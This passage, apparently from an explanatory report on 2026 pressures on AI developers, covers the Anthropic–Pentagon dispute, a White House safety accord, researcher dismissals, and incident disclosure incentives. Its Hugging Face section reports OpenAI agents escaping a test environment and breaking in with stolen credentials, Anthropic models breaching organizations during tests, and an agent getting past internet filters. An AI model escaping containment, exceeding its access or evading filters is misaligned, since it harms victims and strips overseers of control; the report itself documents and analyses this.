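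The government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic still had both limits in place that November. The dispute shows that a developer can keep a promise under heavy pressure from its own government. It is weaker evidence that public opinion was the reason, because Anthropic had refused in private before most people knew about the dispute.

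### The Hugging Face intrusion and the training pauses

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find information they needed for a task (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

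Critics wanted to know what had happened and whether OpenAI could control its agents. OpenAI brought in METR, the independent testing group, which reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, and it later reported a fourth case. Meta disclosed a testing incident too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

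Both companies also stopped some of their work:

- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- OpenAI paused again in late September, after agents behaved unpredictably on US government websites. This pause covered all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with access to tools. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in new safeguards.

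The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, a Russian-language report, counts the September pause as OpenAI's second in three months.

The companies had good reasons to pause even if nobody had heard about the incidents, so public pressure may not explain these pauses. A developer whose agents have escaped from a test needs to repair the test before running it again. Breaking into another company's servers with stolen credentials could also bring lawsuits or a criminal investigation. OpenAI attributed the September pause to its own finding that an agent had got past its internet filters on the 20th.

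Public pressure explains the disclosures better. OpenAI could have repaired its systems without inviting outsiders to write a report that would embarrass it. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion, so OpenAI could decide only how much to admit. Anthropic was under less pressure to disclose, since some of its incidents dated back to April. It may have searched its records because of the news about OpenAI, or expected less blame for disclosing second.

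The first pauses were short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days after METR's report came out and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, the following week. It may have waited for the report before restarting, but it may equally have restarted because its repairs were finished.

### Pressure from abroad

Foreign governments also responded to the year's AI incidents. Australia opened an inquiry into a breach of the portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. If an inquiry finds a company responsible, the government can stop buying from it, which gives the government more leverage than it has over a foreign army. But Australia is a small market compared with the United States, and an inquiry does not by itself change how a developer trains or tests its models.

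On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI. The companies were warning governments, so the briefing is hard to count as government pressure on companies. Eleven days earlier, Amodei had published a call for developers to slow down, and Altman had agreed with it. OpenAI's second pause came within days of the briefing, but the incident that prompted it had happened three days before. The United States can also veto any Security Council resolution that would bind its companies.

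World leaders also issued a declaration on AI at the General Assembly. Such a declaration can show how widely governments share a concern, but it creates no legal duty for a developer in California. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a channel that the United States and China agreed on in September for reporting AI incidents to each other, but that arrangement is between two governments.

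The evidence of influence on developers is weaker for foreign pressure than for the other three cases. A developer's own government can ban it from government contracts or restrict its exports within days, and most foreign governments can't make a comparable threat.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). The White House had already tried twice to manage the most powerful models without a law. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine such models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In early August the White House met the main developers to clear up confusion about its rules, then kept the rules private (Nolan, *Washington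 is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

The signatories promised four layers of control:

1. Monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
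4. Have an independent committee of the board receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find.

The promise about hacking came after three of the signatories disclosed incidents of that kind, so publicity about the incidents probably influenced the text. The promise of outside evaluators was less of a concession, because about two weeks earlier Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to letting evaluators work inside their companies.

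The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump told reporters it was "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance also defended working with developers instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a post that it was "a significant positive step" that every major American lab had accepted several layers of audit (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

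Critics doubt that the promises require much. The accord names no common auditor or standard way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes complaints that the controls are unclear and do not seem to apply to the rest of the industry. IANS reports criticism that the government will depend on the companies' own assurances until it can assess their models itself.

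The bigger weakness for reputational pressure, though, is that the auditors report to the board, and none of the four points requires a company to publish their findings. A developer could ignore a damning audit for a year, and the public might never hear about it unless an employee spoke up.

A promise like this could still gain some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. If an AI agent damaged a business, for example, the owner's lawyers could ask why the developer had skipped an audit that its competitors considered critical. The developer would presumably reply that the accord was voluntary, and nobody knows yet which argument a court would favour.

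Since then, the government has taken most of the steps. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that is to report within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. It first met in the last week of October to consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several leading developers for unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts links this tougher enforcement to the summer's break-ins, though Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

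OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details within weeks. This is a step towards the third layer, though acting on an unwelcome finding is much harder than signing a contract.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI made that statement while defending its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It had fired them around the start of October, and on October 8 they published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

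Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, which is one of the best ways to catch misbehaviour.

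Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this as accusing him of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. The letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three researchers also denied being the source of an article in The Information, a technology news site, about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model (Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026)).

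OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. The company insisted that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. In its full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it also promised to keep working closely with independent safety organizations.

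Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three researchers mishandled. Companies often have good reasons to keep such details private, and the researchers have an interest in presenting their dismissal as punishment for speaking out. But the effect on their former colleagues may be the same whatever the true reason, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR broke the rules will probably say less to METR.

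### How pressure backfires on companies

Pressure can also make developers less willing to make commitments or disclose information, though the evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

The evidence is strongest for political hostility. Federal judge Lin examined the government's own records and found that it had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that its actions had chilled speech. The Pentagon had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", so Anthropic's attempt to win public support seems to have made the Pentagon angrier. The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation under a different law, but said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in the case before her.

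There is also good evidence that voluntary promises can weaken support for laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this on voters, activists and government officials. Modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry took part. The White House accord, backed by six of the best-known AI companies, could well have the same effect.

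The evidence that pledges can forestall laws is fairly strong, but the evidence that these developers signed this one for that purpose is weak. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* notes that Amodei has called for regulation of all American frontier developers, and the pledge itself says that it may make sense to turn its promises into law. It was the administration that plainly preferred a pledge to a law. Ferguson has even warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

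Several AI developers have narrowed their promises, but it is hard to establish why. Google deleted its pledge, Anthropic gave up most of its limits on military use, and several companies have made their promises to pause conditional on what their rivals do. Pressure from the Pentagon caused the change in Anthropic's military terms. There is little sign that public criticism caused the other changes, because competition explains them at least as well. Criticism could still contribute to narrower promises in future, since a company that has seen Anthropic attacked for dropping an ambitious pledge may decide never to make one.

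The evidence on whether pressure reduces disclosure is mixed. Google tried to hide its work on Maven because it feared bad publicity, and the OpenAI dismissals may discourage researchers from talking to outsiders. But in the summer of 2026, when criticism was unusually heavy, developers disclosed more about their failures than ever before.

A cost-benefit calculation may explain why AI developers disclose some incidents and hide others. If admitting an incident does a company 10 units of harm and getting caught hiding it does 40, the company is better off admitting it when it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 25%. When its agents have broken into somebody else's servers, that chance is high because the victim may well notice. When an agent misbehaves entirely inside the company, the chance is close to zero unless an employee talks. Harsher criticism of companies that admit incidents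 gives them more reason to stay silent. If admitting an incident did 20 units of harm, the threshold would rise to 50%.

Companies that disclose the most may therefore suffer for it, though this is unproven. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year. One searches its records thoroughly and publishes eight, while the other barely looks and publishes two. Newspapers that count published incidents will make the careful developer look four times as dangerous. This may have happened to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose incidents dominated the coverage in 2026, but nobody outside the industry knows how many incidents their rivals had. OpenAI's agents also did more damage than most, so it would have drawn heavy criticism anyway. Openness has rewards too. The same two companies publish more about their safety work than most, and they received the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's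 index.
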